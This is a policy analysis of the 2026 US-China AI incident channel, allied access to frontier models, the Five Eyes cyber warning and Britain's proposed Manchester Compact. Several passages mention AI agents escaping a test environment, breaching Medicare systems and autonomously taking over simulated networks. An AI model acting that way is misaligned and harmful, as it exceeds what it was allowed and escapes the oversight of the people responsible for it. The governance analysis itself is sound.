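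China published its account of the meeting first. In it, Xi proposes that the two countries jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse of AI" and insists that humans must keep control of it, while Trump calls for more cooperation on AI. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had not issued its own account by the next morning. At that point, the only official record of Trump's private remarks was Chinese, and it was hard to reconcile with what he had posted in public.

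The White House released its fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, and China released a list of eight results on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passage from each. Both passages are three sentences long and match almost word for word, so officials probably negotiated the wording together. That makes the September commitment firmer than anything on AI from the Beijing summit.

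| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to set up a channel for "SI incidents" | Agreement to set up a channel for "AI incidents" |
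| New name for AI | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |
| Misuse and human control | Not in the passage on AI | In the account of the 24 September meeting, but not in the list of results |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The disagreement over what to call AI could cause confusion. On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to the White House. China's Foreign Ministry was still using "AI" on 28 September. The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" for all advanced AI, but most people use it for AI far more capable than any human. A Chinese official might therefore reasonably think that an "SI incident" must involve such a system.

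The Chinese wording was more accurate about the status of the talks. Bessent said in November that the two countries were still establishing the dialogue, according to *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026).

More importantly, both texts replaced the notification mechanism Bessent had proposed with a communication channel. A notification mechanism implies a duty to notify, whereas a channel only provides the means to do so. Both texts also dropped his reference to incidents that could affect national security, which was the nearest thing to a threshold in the original proposal. Neither government has explained the changes. China may have refused to accept a duty to report, or the drafters may simply have wanted a short text that both presidents could approve.

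Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give.

The two governments also disagree about global governance of AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry, when asked whether the bilateral talks were enough to govern AI worldwide, replied that the United Nations should be the main channel. The two countries can still run an incident line, which needs only two parties, but their disagreement would matter if either wanted to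 turn what they learned into global rules.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

On 10 November, nine days before the next meeting, Bessent gave the most detailed public description of the plan so far, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

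The word "serious" partly restored the threshold that had disappeared in September, and "alerting" partly restored the idea of notification. But both words came from one official's prepared remarks. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that Bessent wanted either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. On that reading, a government would use the channel to report that one of its country's models had done something dangerous. It is unclear whether a victim could use it to ask for help.

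On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips. The new restrictions cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing hardware. Bessent later said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. He also played down his earlier differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

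The presidents still discussed AI three days later, which suggests that both sides could keep the two subjects apart, at least for a day. Keeping them apart will be harder in the dialogue itself. MacCarthy and Schonander list chip controls and Chinese access to American models among the questions the two sides need to settle for the talks to make progress. A Chinese official who has just lost access to rented chips has less reason to believe an American who says that sharing test methods is only about safety. American officials can answer that the controls also serve safety, because they limit how many copies of a model a hostile agency can run.

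In Shenzhen, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December in "The AI arms race has a new front". In its account, China called for keeping AI "always under human control". Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) describes the two leaders as taking contrasting approaches, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

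Trump's two positions are compatible, because a guardrail can be a private understanding between two governments, while global regulation would bind other countries and need an institution to enforce it. It is unclear whether "joint guardrails" meant anything new. Trump had talked of working with Xi on guardrails in May, rejected any guardrail except the Justice Department in September, and returned to the idea in November, without ever naming one. Xi's phrase had barely changed since September, and neither phrase adds to the September text.

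### Whether the dialogue met in November

There seems to be no public record of the dialogue holding its promised session by the end of November. According to EconoTimes, the session was still to come as of 17 November. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, but when he listed the trip's achievements on CNBC on 20 November, his reported remarks did not include a session.

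The two governments could still claim to have kept their promise of an "exchange", because the presidents exchanged views on AI on 19 November. China's Commerce Ministry had already set a low standard for what qualified by counting a discussion during trade talks as the first dialogue. Officials may also have met without announcing it. But a conversation between two presidents is a poor substitute for a working session, because presidents don't compare test methods or decide who will take calls at night.

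The failure of the previous attempt is more worrying than a missed month, which would matter little in itself. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that neither the channel opened at Geneva in 2024 nor the State Department post that helped run it survived the change of American administration. The new channel depends heavily on Bessent, and it could also disappear if he left office before the two sides had appointed permanent staff.

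### Humans in "major" military actions

Only Bessent reported that the Shenzhen summit had produced an agreement on human involvement in military decisions made by AI. He told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A moment later, he described the agreement as a rule against launching a "major military operation" without human involvement.

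These are three different rules. The first covers every military decision, down to one drone's choice of route. The second covers only major actions, but from start to finish. The third covers only the moment of launch, so a human could start an operation and leave AI to run the rest.

Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Xi called for human control in general terms, which is consistent with the agreement, but he did not mention armed forces. In 2024, by contrast, both governments published the statement by Presidents Biden and Xi on human control over nuclear weapons, so anyone can cite it. Bessent was also the only source for the May protocol against non-state actors, which the September text did not include. He was in a position to know what the presidents said and may have reported it correctly, but other governments cannot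 yet treat his account as a Chinese commitment.

Even if China confirmed the agreement, it might not cover cyberattacks. Most states treat breaking into a network to steal information as spying, not as a military action. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, while China's Ministry of State Security is a civilian agency, so a rule about military decisions could apply to the NSA but not to the ministry. It is also unclear what would count as "major". Dormant code planted in a power company's network does no immediate damage, but in a war it might do more harm than sinking a ship.

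The word "involved" also sets a very low standard. Humans were involved throughout the 2025 espionage campaign, although Anthropic's Claude did most of the work. In AISI's December test, GPT-6.2 Astra worked alone for hours after a person gave it an objective. Under the loosest of Bessent's three versions, an army could use a model this way against a real power grid and still comply, because a person had launched the operation.

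A stricter rule would need to specify which decisions a person must make, what that person must know, and whether the operation stops if nobody responds. Outsiders could not easily check compliance, because the victim of a cyberattack sees the commands but not who approved them. In practice the agreement is therefore closest to the 2024 nuclear statement, since each government would be keeping a rule it already favours.

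### What a working channel needs

A channel for AI incidents has to let officials in one capital send urgent messages that officials in the other will believe, and building that trust is harder than setting up the equipment.

The two sides first need a threshold for which incidents to report through the channel. If every action like the 19 in AISI's July incident required a message, the recipients would soon stop reading them. A threshold based on damage might exclude a case like the Medicare breach in Australia, though a government would certainly want to hear about an AI model inside its systems. It may work better to define incidents by their target, for example any unauthorised entry by an AI agent into a government network, a hospital or a port, whether or not it causes damage.

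Someone then has to be awake to read the message. In winter Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington, so nine-to-five offices in the two cities are never open at the same time. A message sent at 10 a.m. on a Monday in Beijing arrives at 9 p.m. on Sunday in Washington, and goes unread for 12 hours if nobody sees it until the office opens. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took over AISI's simulated network in under six hours. OpenAI's warning to Australia went unread for well over a day.

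The recipient must also know that a warning is genuine. A language model can imitate a ministry's style, and other tools can copy a minister's voice, so a third party trying to provoke a crisis could fake an alert or a confession. The two sides can solve this by agreeing on codes and exchanging them before a crisis.

A duty to reply is politically harder. It could require only confirmation within an hour that the message has arrived and that a named official is looking into it. The reply would reveal nothing else, but the sender would know that the other government is not ignoring an attack. A duty to answer "Was this you?" would be much less useful, because a government that had carried out the attack would probably lie.

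Both sides need to protect their secrets. To prove that an intrusion happened, the victim may have to show how the attacker got in, and the other government's hackers could then use the same flaw. A country that reports a dangerous model may reveal what its developers can build. The two sides could limit the first message to times, network addresses and the type of system affected, and agree not to use it for intelligence or as grounds for sanctions. Neither could verify that the other was keeping that promise, so the first messages would probably be cautious.

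The governments also depend on companies to tell them about incidents, as OpenAI's long delay in reporting the Medicare breach showed. If the victim had been China, Washington could not have warned Beijing, even through a fully staffed channel, until OpenAI reported the breach.

### Earlier hotlines

Some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone", according to Berkowitz. Washington and Moscow opened that line in 1963, as a teleprinter link. They had reason to want one because during the Cuban missile crisis the year before, the American government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

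The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in writing on how the hotline would work. Each side wrote in its own language, prepared the code tapes for its own messages and sent them through the embassies, so neither had to reveal its best encryption. Operators tested the line every hour. Each government had to keep its end working and deliver incoming messages to its leader promptly, but the leader did not have to answer. The Soviet Union first used the line in a crisis in 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war.

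| Agreement | What it is for | What a government has to do |
|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet hotline, 1963 | Emergencies | Keep the line working and deliver messages promptly |
| US-Soviet nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | Accidental or unexplained incidents that risk nuclear war | Notify the other side immediately |
| US-Russian cyber link, 2013 | Questions about cyber incidents of national concern | Staff centres around the clock |
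| US-Chinese cybercrime arrangement, 2015 | Requests for help with malicious cyber activity | Respond in good time and report on investigations |
| US-Chinese AI channel, 2026 | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents" | Nothing published |

The 1971 agreement is the closest model for what Bessent first proposed, because it has both a trigger and a duty to notify. The American and Soviet governments agreed to it eight years after they set up the hotline, so a stronger agreement could still follow the September text. But a nuclear detonation is much easier to recognise than an AI incident.

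The 2015 arrangement is a less encouraging precedent. Alongside their promise on trade secrets, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that each country should respond promptly to the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity coming from its own territory. They also agreed on a hotline for problems with these requests. These written commitments went further than the 2026 channel does, but they did not stop later disputes about Chinese hacking. Neither government's 2026 text on AI mentions the 2015 arrangement.

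A cyber hotline can at least carry a message between rivals. In October 2016 the Obama administration used its link with Russia to warn against interference in the American election. Russia received the warning but continued to deny the hacking.

American officials have complained for decades that China doesn't answer the phone in a crisis. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, killing the Chinese pilot and forcing the Americans to land on the island of Hainan. American diplomats and officers spent hours trying to reach a senior Chinese official, although a hotline had linked the two presidents since 1998. The two militaries agreed on their own telephone link in 2008. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, President Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said that a Chinese crisis line had rung for hours in an empty room.

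In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, and China declined. Its Defense Ministry later said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Staffing a new channel at night can prevent unanswered calls, but it cannot help if the leadership has decided not to talk.

Chinese reluctance has at least two plausible explanations. Officials may lack authority to say anything until the Communist Party's leaders have settled on a position, which takes time when speed matters. Some in Beijing also suspect that a reliable crisis line makes it safer for American forces to operate close to China. The first explanation applies fully to AI, but the second applies less, since China has no similar reason to want incidents with runaway agents to remain dangerous. A requirement only to acknowledge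 messages might help, because a duty officer could do that without waiting for anyone's decision.

China has suspended talks with the United States in anger, including several military ones after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. The United States has also failed to keep up dialogue, letting the Geneva talks on AI lapse after an election.

### An intrusion at a port

Suppose that in January the software that directs the cranes at the Chinese port of Ningbo begins to fail, and ships start to queue outside the harbour. The port's engineers find an intruder trying hundreds of commands a minute and adapting to each error, which suggests an AI agent. They trace the connection to rented servers in Virginia.

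Chinese officials have three explanations to consider. A criminal gang may have rented the servers. An American company's AI agent may have escaped its test environment, as OpenAI's did. Or the American government may be attacking. Each calls for a very different response, but the evidence at the port looks much the same for all three.

They might want to use the incident channel, but the published terms do not make clear whether the case qualifies. Nobody has died, though a stopped port costs a great deal of money. If the channel is for a government to report incidents involving its own models, China has nothing to report until someone identifies the model. If the agent is a downloaded copy of China's Kimi K3 running on American servers, either government could argue that the other should have called first.

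Next, someone in Beijing has to send the message. The Commerce Ministry held the first dialogue, the Foreign Ministry speaks about it in public, and the Ministry of State Security would probably have the evidence. China's list of results also mentions a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, separate from the AI channel (Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026)). Chinese officers who suspect an American attack may prefer the military line, so two sets of officials could ask different American departments about the same intrusion.

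It is 9 p.m. on Sunday in Washington. Bessent's Treasury led the talks, but it doesn't investigate intrusions into foreign ports. The NSA or CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, would be better placed to help, and the company that owns the servers could find out who had rented them. No published document specifies which of them would get the message, or how quickly.

If the message does reach the right American official, she could do some good even before ordering any action by replying that the government is investigating and did not authorise the attack. But she would have to be sure that no agency had authorised it, and American agencies keep their operations secret from one another. If she says nothing until she has checked, Chinese officials may take her silence as an answer. The published terms do not require a reply or set a deadline for one.

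To find the culprit, the Americans will want the intruder's commands and details of the flaw it used to get in. Chinese officials will hesitate to describe a weakness in their largest ports to the country that may be exploiting it. The Americans will be equally reluctant to hand over a cloud customer's name. The published terms contain no rule on how each side may use such information.

The hosting company could cut off the servers within minutes if asked, but the published terms don't oblige the American government to ask. An agent that had already copied itself elsewhere might carry on anyway. If the servers belonged to a company whose agent had escaped from a test, the company's logs could settle the matter by Monday evening. If a gang was running a downloaded model, no developer would have logs, so the investigation might take weeks.

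The same gaps would exist if the countries were reversed, and American officials would probably be quicker to suspect the other government. A channel with agreed rules could delay retaliation long enough for the countries to discover the accidental explanation, though it would not identify who was responsible.

### Useful habit or empty promise

The best argument for the talks is that this kind of relationship takes years to build and cannot start in the middle of a crisis. Officials who have met several times know whom to call and what the other side means by its terms. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need to talk regularly. The three work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, and published the paper a few hours before the White House issued its fact sheet.

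Chinese experts make similar arguments. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, wants practical cooperation alongside competition and found it remarkable that the two countries had gone more than two years without official talks. According to AI Safety in China, she has also suggested joint or parallel exercises on AI risks and a dialogue on terminology. An exercise on a case like the port would quickly reveal most of the missing terms. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the September agreements as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two presidents.

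Sceptics can point out that neither country has given anything up, and that Trump said before the Washington meeting that he wanted to leave AI where it was. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it very difficult to "take aggressive action together". In July the China analyst Paul Triolo expected the first meeting to solve no major problems but perhaps to produce agreement on basic terms, such as what defines a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). Judging by what the governments have published, even that forecast was too optimistic.

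Empty talks can also do harm. They let both presidents claim to be dealing with the danger, and an official who relies on an unstaffed channel may lose hours waiting for a reply. Bessent had limited expectations, saying after Shenzhen that he was approaching the relationship from "a very realistic point of view". According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), his stated aim was to reduce America's risks from China without cutting ties.

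The evidence up to early December supports the sceptics' description of the channel's current state, but its defenders have the better case for continuing it. The governments have agreed that a channel should exist and have published almost nothing about how it would work. But maintaining it takes very little effort and requires neither side to give up a weapon, and the accidents it is meant for have already begun to happen to other countries. Each government could also easily check whether it works by sending the other a routine test message and timing the reply.

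## Allied governments: warnings and access

The incident channel between Washington and Beijing does not include other governments, although the Medicare breach happened in Australia. Most American allies don't make the leading models and don't control when they are released. In 2026 they warned their own organisations, asked for access and proposed international rules, with uneven results. The European Union's cybersecurity agency waited more than three months for a model Anthropic had offered it. In September, the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from Britain's testers until the US government had examined them.

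### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026 the heads of six cybersecurity agencies published a three-page statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. The agencies come from the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The agency heads predict that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and they write that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

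The agencies don't explain how anyone would recognise this transformation, so the forecast is hard to check. They also use "months" for a different claim, that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date that quickly. They write that AI "is already here" and that adversaries already use it to move faster.

Some press summaries got the timing wrong. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away* that AI capable of supercharging attacks was months from public release. The agencies did not mention release dates, and GPT-5.5 had been publicly available since April. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) placed the attacks themselves in the future. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026) came closer, describing a technology poised to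 make hacking much more powerful. These errors could delay preparations, since an organization such as a hospital may put off dealing with the danger until next year's budget if its board thinks it is months away.

The agencies give no evidence for their forecast and name no model, attack, test or hostile country. *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, adds that frontier AI can find and exploit flaws at unprecedented speed and scale, but also gives no example. The six officials probably had good evidence, since AISI had published its first Mythos results in April and the NSA had tried the model on classified networks. But they may have relied on those same tests, so their statement adds little independent support for the results.

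The agencies want boards and chief executives to treat cyber risk as their own responsibility, and they list five practical steps:

1. Disconnect systems that don't need to be reachable.
2. Install security updates faster.
3. Deal with software that its maker no longer supports.
4. Limit who can get into critical systems.
5. Rehearse the response to a break-in.

The agencies concede that none of this advice is new. The first two steps would have protected the hospital with the forgotten server, but many organisations have ignored the same advice for years. The agencies set no target that a board could hold its staff to, such as a number of days for installing an update.

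They also urge defenders to use AI. On the day they published this advice, nobody could use Anthropic's two newest models because of the American ban on foreign users.

### Europe's wait for Mythos

Anthropic's first partners for Mythos were mostly American. AISI tested the model in April, but no EU institution had access. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups asked the European Commission to get access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led OpenAI's talks with the Commission, had written to offer access to the company's new model.

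At the end of May, Commission officials went to San Francisco to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos. Within days, the company told them that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides had not agreed on terms, although The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* treated the offer as the end of the standoff. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explains that the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model.

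The talks also covered how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, which cites the Financial Times. This was reasonable to negotiate, since an ally can worry as much as a Chinese bank about revealing its weaknesses to an American company.

By 7 July Fable 5 had returned for everyone, but Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* notes that only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5 after the ban ended. The Commission confirmed only on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Euronews (2026) was premature in reporting on 7 July that ENISA had gained restricted access and that Commerce had restored the models worldwide.

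By then 101 days had passed since Bloomberg reported the offer. The ban on foreigners lasted only 18 of those days, so it can't explain most of the delay by itself. Washington's continuing limits on Mythos 5 and the argument over terms presumably explain the rest, but no published account separates their effects.

ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence, and it did not get Mythos 5.1, the latest version. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has disclosed which safeguards are active. If the model refuses to write exploits, ENISA can use it to look for flaws but will learn little about what an attacker could do with it. OpenAI gave ENISA its GPT-6 Astra model about a week after releasing it. ENISA had already received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

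The EU has some legal leverage. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for models that pose systemic risks, and it said it would seek access to models if necessary. The Next Web presents ENISA's tests as an early example of that law at work, but this is doubtful because Anthropic made its offer two months before the power took effect, and the Commission hasn't said whether pressure played any part. The Act applies to models on the EU market, so it probably wouldn't cover a model that a company kept out of Europe.

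In July the European Commission published a plan for dealing with such models, the *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Commission promises a "blueprint" for access to advanced AI by the end of 2026 and criteria for independent evaluators by 2027. The Commission is also building a secure platform where hospitals, energy companies and others can test AI tools. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, considers the blueprint the plan's most significant measure but notes that the plan has no legal force. The next negotiation could be much shorter if Europeans settle in advance how they will guard a model, but the blueprint can't compel Anthropic or the White House to agree.

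### Britain and the White House

Britain had a head start through AISI, but the June ban covered it like any other foreign country. Keir Starmer's government asked for an exemption, but *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) reported that White House officials had signalled there was "zero chance" of one. The other G7 allies could expect the same answer, according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic’s most advanced* (2026), which relays a New York Post report.

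The stated fear of hostile military intelligence was a weak reason to exclude British officials, although every additional user makes a leak more likely. *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (The News International, 2026) reported that French and German intelligence agencies were now working with European companies. That would make them less dependent on Washington, but none of the models that led AISI's hacking tests was European.

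After Commerce lifted the ban, the White House kept some control over access. In July, two people told CNBC that it had begun to dictate which organisations would get the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of the CNBC report, includes a White House official's reply that the government does not approve companies' releases.

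In September the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) new models until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays Politico's report of the request. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI.

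A short delay is defensible if it lets the government use the model to find flaws in its own networks before many outsiders have access. But AISI also tests models' safeguards, and if it gets a model late, the developer has less time to fix any weaknesses before release. An open-ended delay would therefore harm American users too.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Neither the administration nor the two companies had yet responded, according to a Reuters report in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). In November AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, so the reversal appears to have been real, at least for OpenAI.

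| Who wanted access | When | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | April | Anthropic | Tested Mythos Preview |
| ENISA | May to September | Anthropic, under American restrictions from June | Mythos 5, for defence only |
| British government | June | White House | No exemption from the ban |
| AISI | September | Anthropic, in coordination with the US government | No Mythos 5.1 |
| AISI | November | OpenAI, after the White House reportedly withdrew its request | Tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release |

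None of these decisions publicly guaranteed an ally access to the next model. NATO also joined Project Glasswing, according to Techzine, but the terms are not public. Beijing will probably find NATO's access harder to accept as defensive than ENISA's, because NATO is a military alliance.

### The G7 summit at Evian

Leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, days after the ban began. The heads of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, joined a working session, a first for the G7 according to the G7 Research Group (2026). Sources told reporters that the leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, which would give allied countries access to advanced American models. According to the Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, the allies could use these models to build stronger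 defences against rivals such as China.

The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) does not mention the scheme and covers frontier AI in a single paragraph. The leaders ask finance ministers and central bankers to discuss AI's risks and opportunities, including for banks. They ask the G7's cyber expert group, which works on the financial sector, to share more information and identify good practice "as appropriate". They also encourage cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another more.

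The paragraph sets no deadline and no rule for governments' own hacking. It does not mention the ban, although the leaders, in a passage on energy, urge all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions". The G7 Research Group judged that the substance of Evian's digital commitments made up for their small number. That judgment is too generous on cyber risk, because the request to the expert group may help banks, which were already the US Treasury's main concern, but offers little to hospitals or ports.

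The "trusted partners" that Commerce exempted from the ban nine days after the summit were organisations responsible for American infrastructure, not allied governments.

### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer as prime minister, did not initially see AI as a priority, according to *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* (Manthorpe). *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by September he was offering Britain as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement. Britain will chair the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact", which he outlined on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

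The compact's central principle is that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Burnham worries most about AI that improves itself without human direction, though he also wants to keep models away from "bad actors". He proposes four guardrails.

| Guardrail | What Burnham proposes | Likely effect on governments' own hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | AI does what people want, and they can notice when it goes wrong and step in | Fewer accidents, but no limit on attacks that a government orders |
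| Disclosure | Developers share what they know about risks and report incidents quickly | Could expose government hackers who misuse a company's model |
| Independent checks | Outside experts can check how developers manage risks | Little, because the checks cover developers and not spy agencies |
| Public benefit | AI serves science and medicine, and bad actors can't get it | Depends on whether a government can count as a bad actor |

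AISI will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The announcement names no other government that supports the compact.

Burnham cited a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, to show why Britain needs better protection at home. His office said that investigations were continuing, but that the attack's speed and nature "suggested" the attackers had used AI tools. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) describes this more firmly as evidence that AI had assisted the attack. As with the Claude espionage campaign, speed alone is weak evidence of AI use.

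Britain has not yet put the guardrails into law. It will seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government plans to pass a cybersecurity bill requiring essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it has promised only to review whether the bill should cover government services. Burnham will find it harder to ask other countries for prompt disclosure if British ministries are exempt from a similar rule.

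A firm deadline for developers to report breaches would be worth having. If OpenAI had been required to notify Australia within 24 hours of recording the Medicare breach, its warning would have arrived by about 13 August instead of 10 September. The deadline would not have helped during the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach. To address that delay, the compact would also need independent experts to check whether developers monitor their agents properly.

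### What the compact would mean for state hackers

Disclosure is the guardrail most likely to affect government hacking, but it would affect some governments more than others. Under the compact, a developer would have to quickly report a case like the espionage campaign that Anthropic blamed on China. It would probably not have to report the NSA's use of Mythos, because a customer that uses a model as its contract allows has not caused an "incident" in the ordinary sense.

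The rule would therefore more often expose governments that access American models covertly than the one that buys access. China would have good reason to object, and it could also avoid the rule by using open models.

Human oversight, the first guardrail, would do more to prevent accidents than attacks. It could help stop a runaway agent in a Chinese port, but it would permit an agent to break into the port on a general's orders, because the agent would be doing what people want and the general could stop it.

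The compact would need promises from governments about their own conduct to restrain them directly. For example, they could agree to keep AI agents out of hospital networks, or to report most of the flaws they find with their models to the software's makers. Burnham's announcement includes neither promise. Such promises would make the compact more useful against state attacks but much harder to agree on, because the governments negotiating it would have to limit their own spies.

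### Two powers or twenty

In November 2015, G20 leaders adopted much the same rule against state hacking to steal trade secrets that Presidents Obama and Xi had agreed on two months earlier. This is a good argument for starting with the United States and China, since other governments could then adopt what the two had agreed. Without their prior agreement, a G20 text restricting state hacking would probably fail, because the group works by consensus.

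A bilateral deal also involves fewer secrets to protect. Companies in the United States and China make most of the leading models, and the two governments can pressure them. Neither government seems eager for Burnham's forum, since Trump rejects global control of AI and China prefers the UN.

However, two powers can agree on a system that leaves other countries without warning. Nothing published about the US-China channel would require the United States to tell Australia about an American AI agent in its networks. Connecting every pair of the G20's 19 member countries would take 171 separate channels, so a shared reporting rule would be simpler. It would also help against criminals who rent servers in third countries.

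Even a G20 agreement would not cover Iran, which France blamed for the refrigerator attacks, or North Korea, which the FBI blamed for the Binance theft, because neither is a member. China also may not see Britain as an honest broker, since Britain belongs to the Five Eyes with the United States and its intelligence agencies reportedly obtained Mythos through AISI. The White House's September request showed that AISI can lose early access to American models, so Burnham can offer other countries AISI's expertise but can't guarantee them tests of the newest models.

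Washington and Beijing should negotiate limits on what they do to each other, because no one else can enforce them. But accident reporting and testing standards should include as many countries as possible, since they require much less of spy agencies and could benefit every country with a computer network.

A multilateral reporting system should include even less technical detail than a bilateral one, because a flaw described to 20 governments could reach 20 intelligence services. The first alert could give only the time of the incident, the affected organisation and the developer of the AI agent, leaving the victim and the developer to exchange the rest privately. Those three details would have been enough for Australia to start investigating the Medicare breach.
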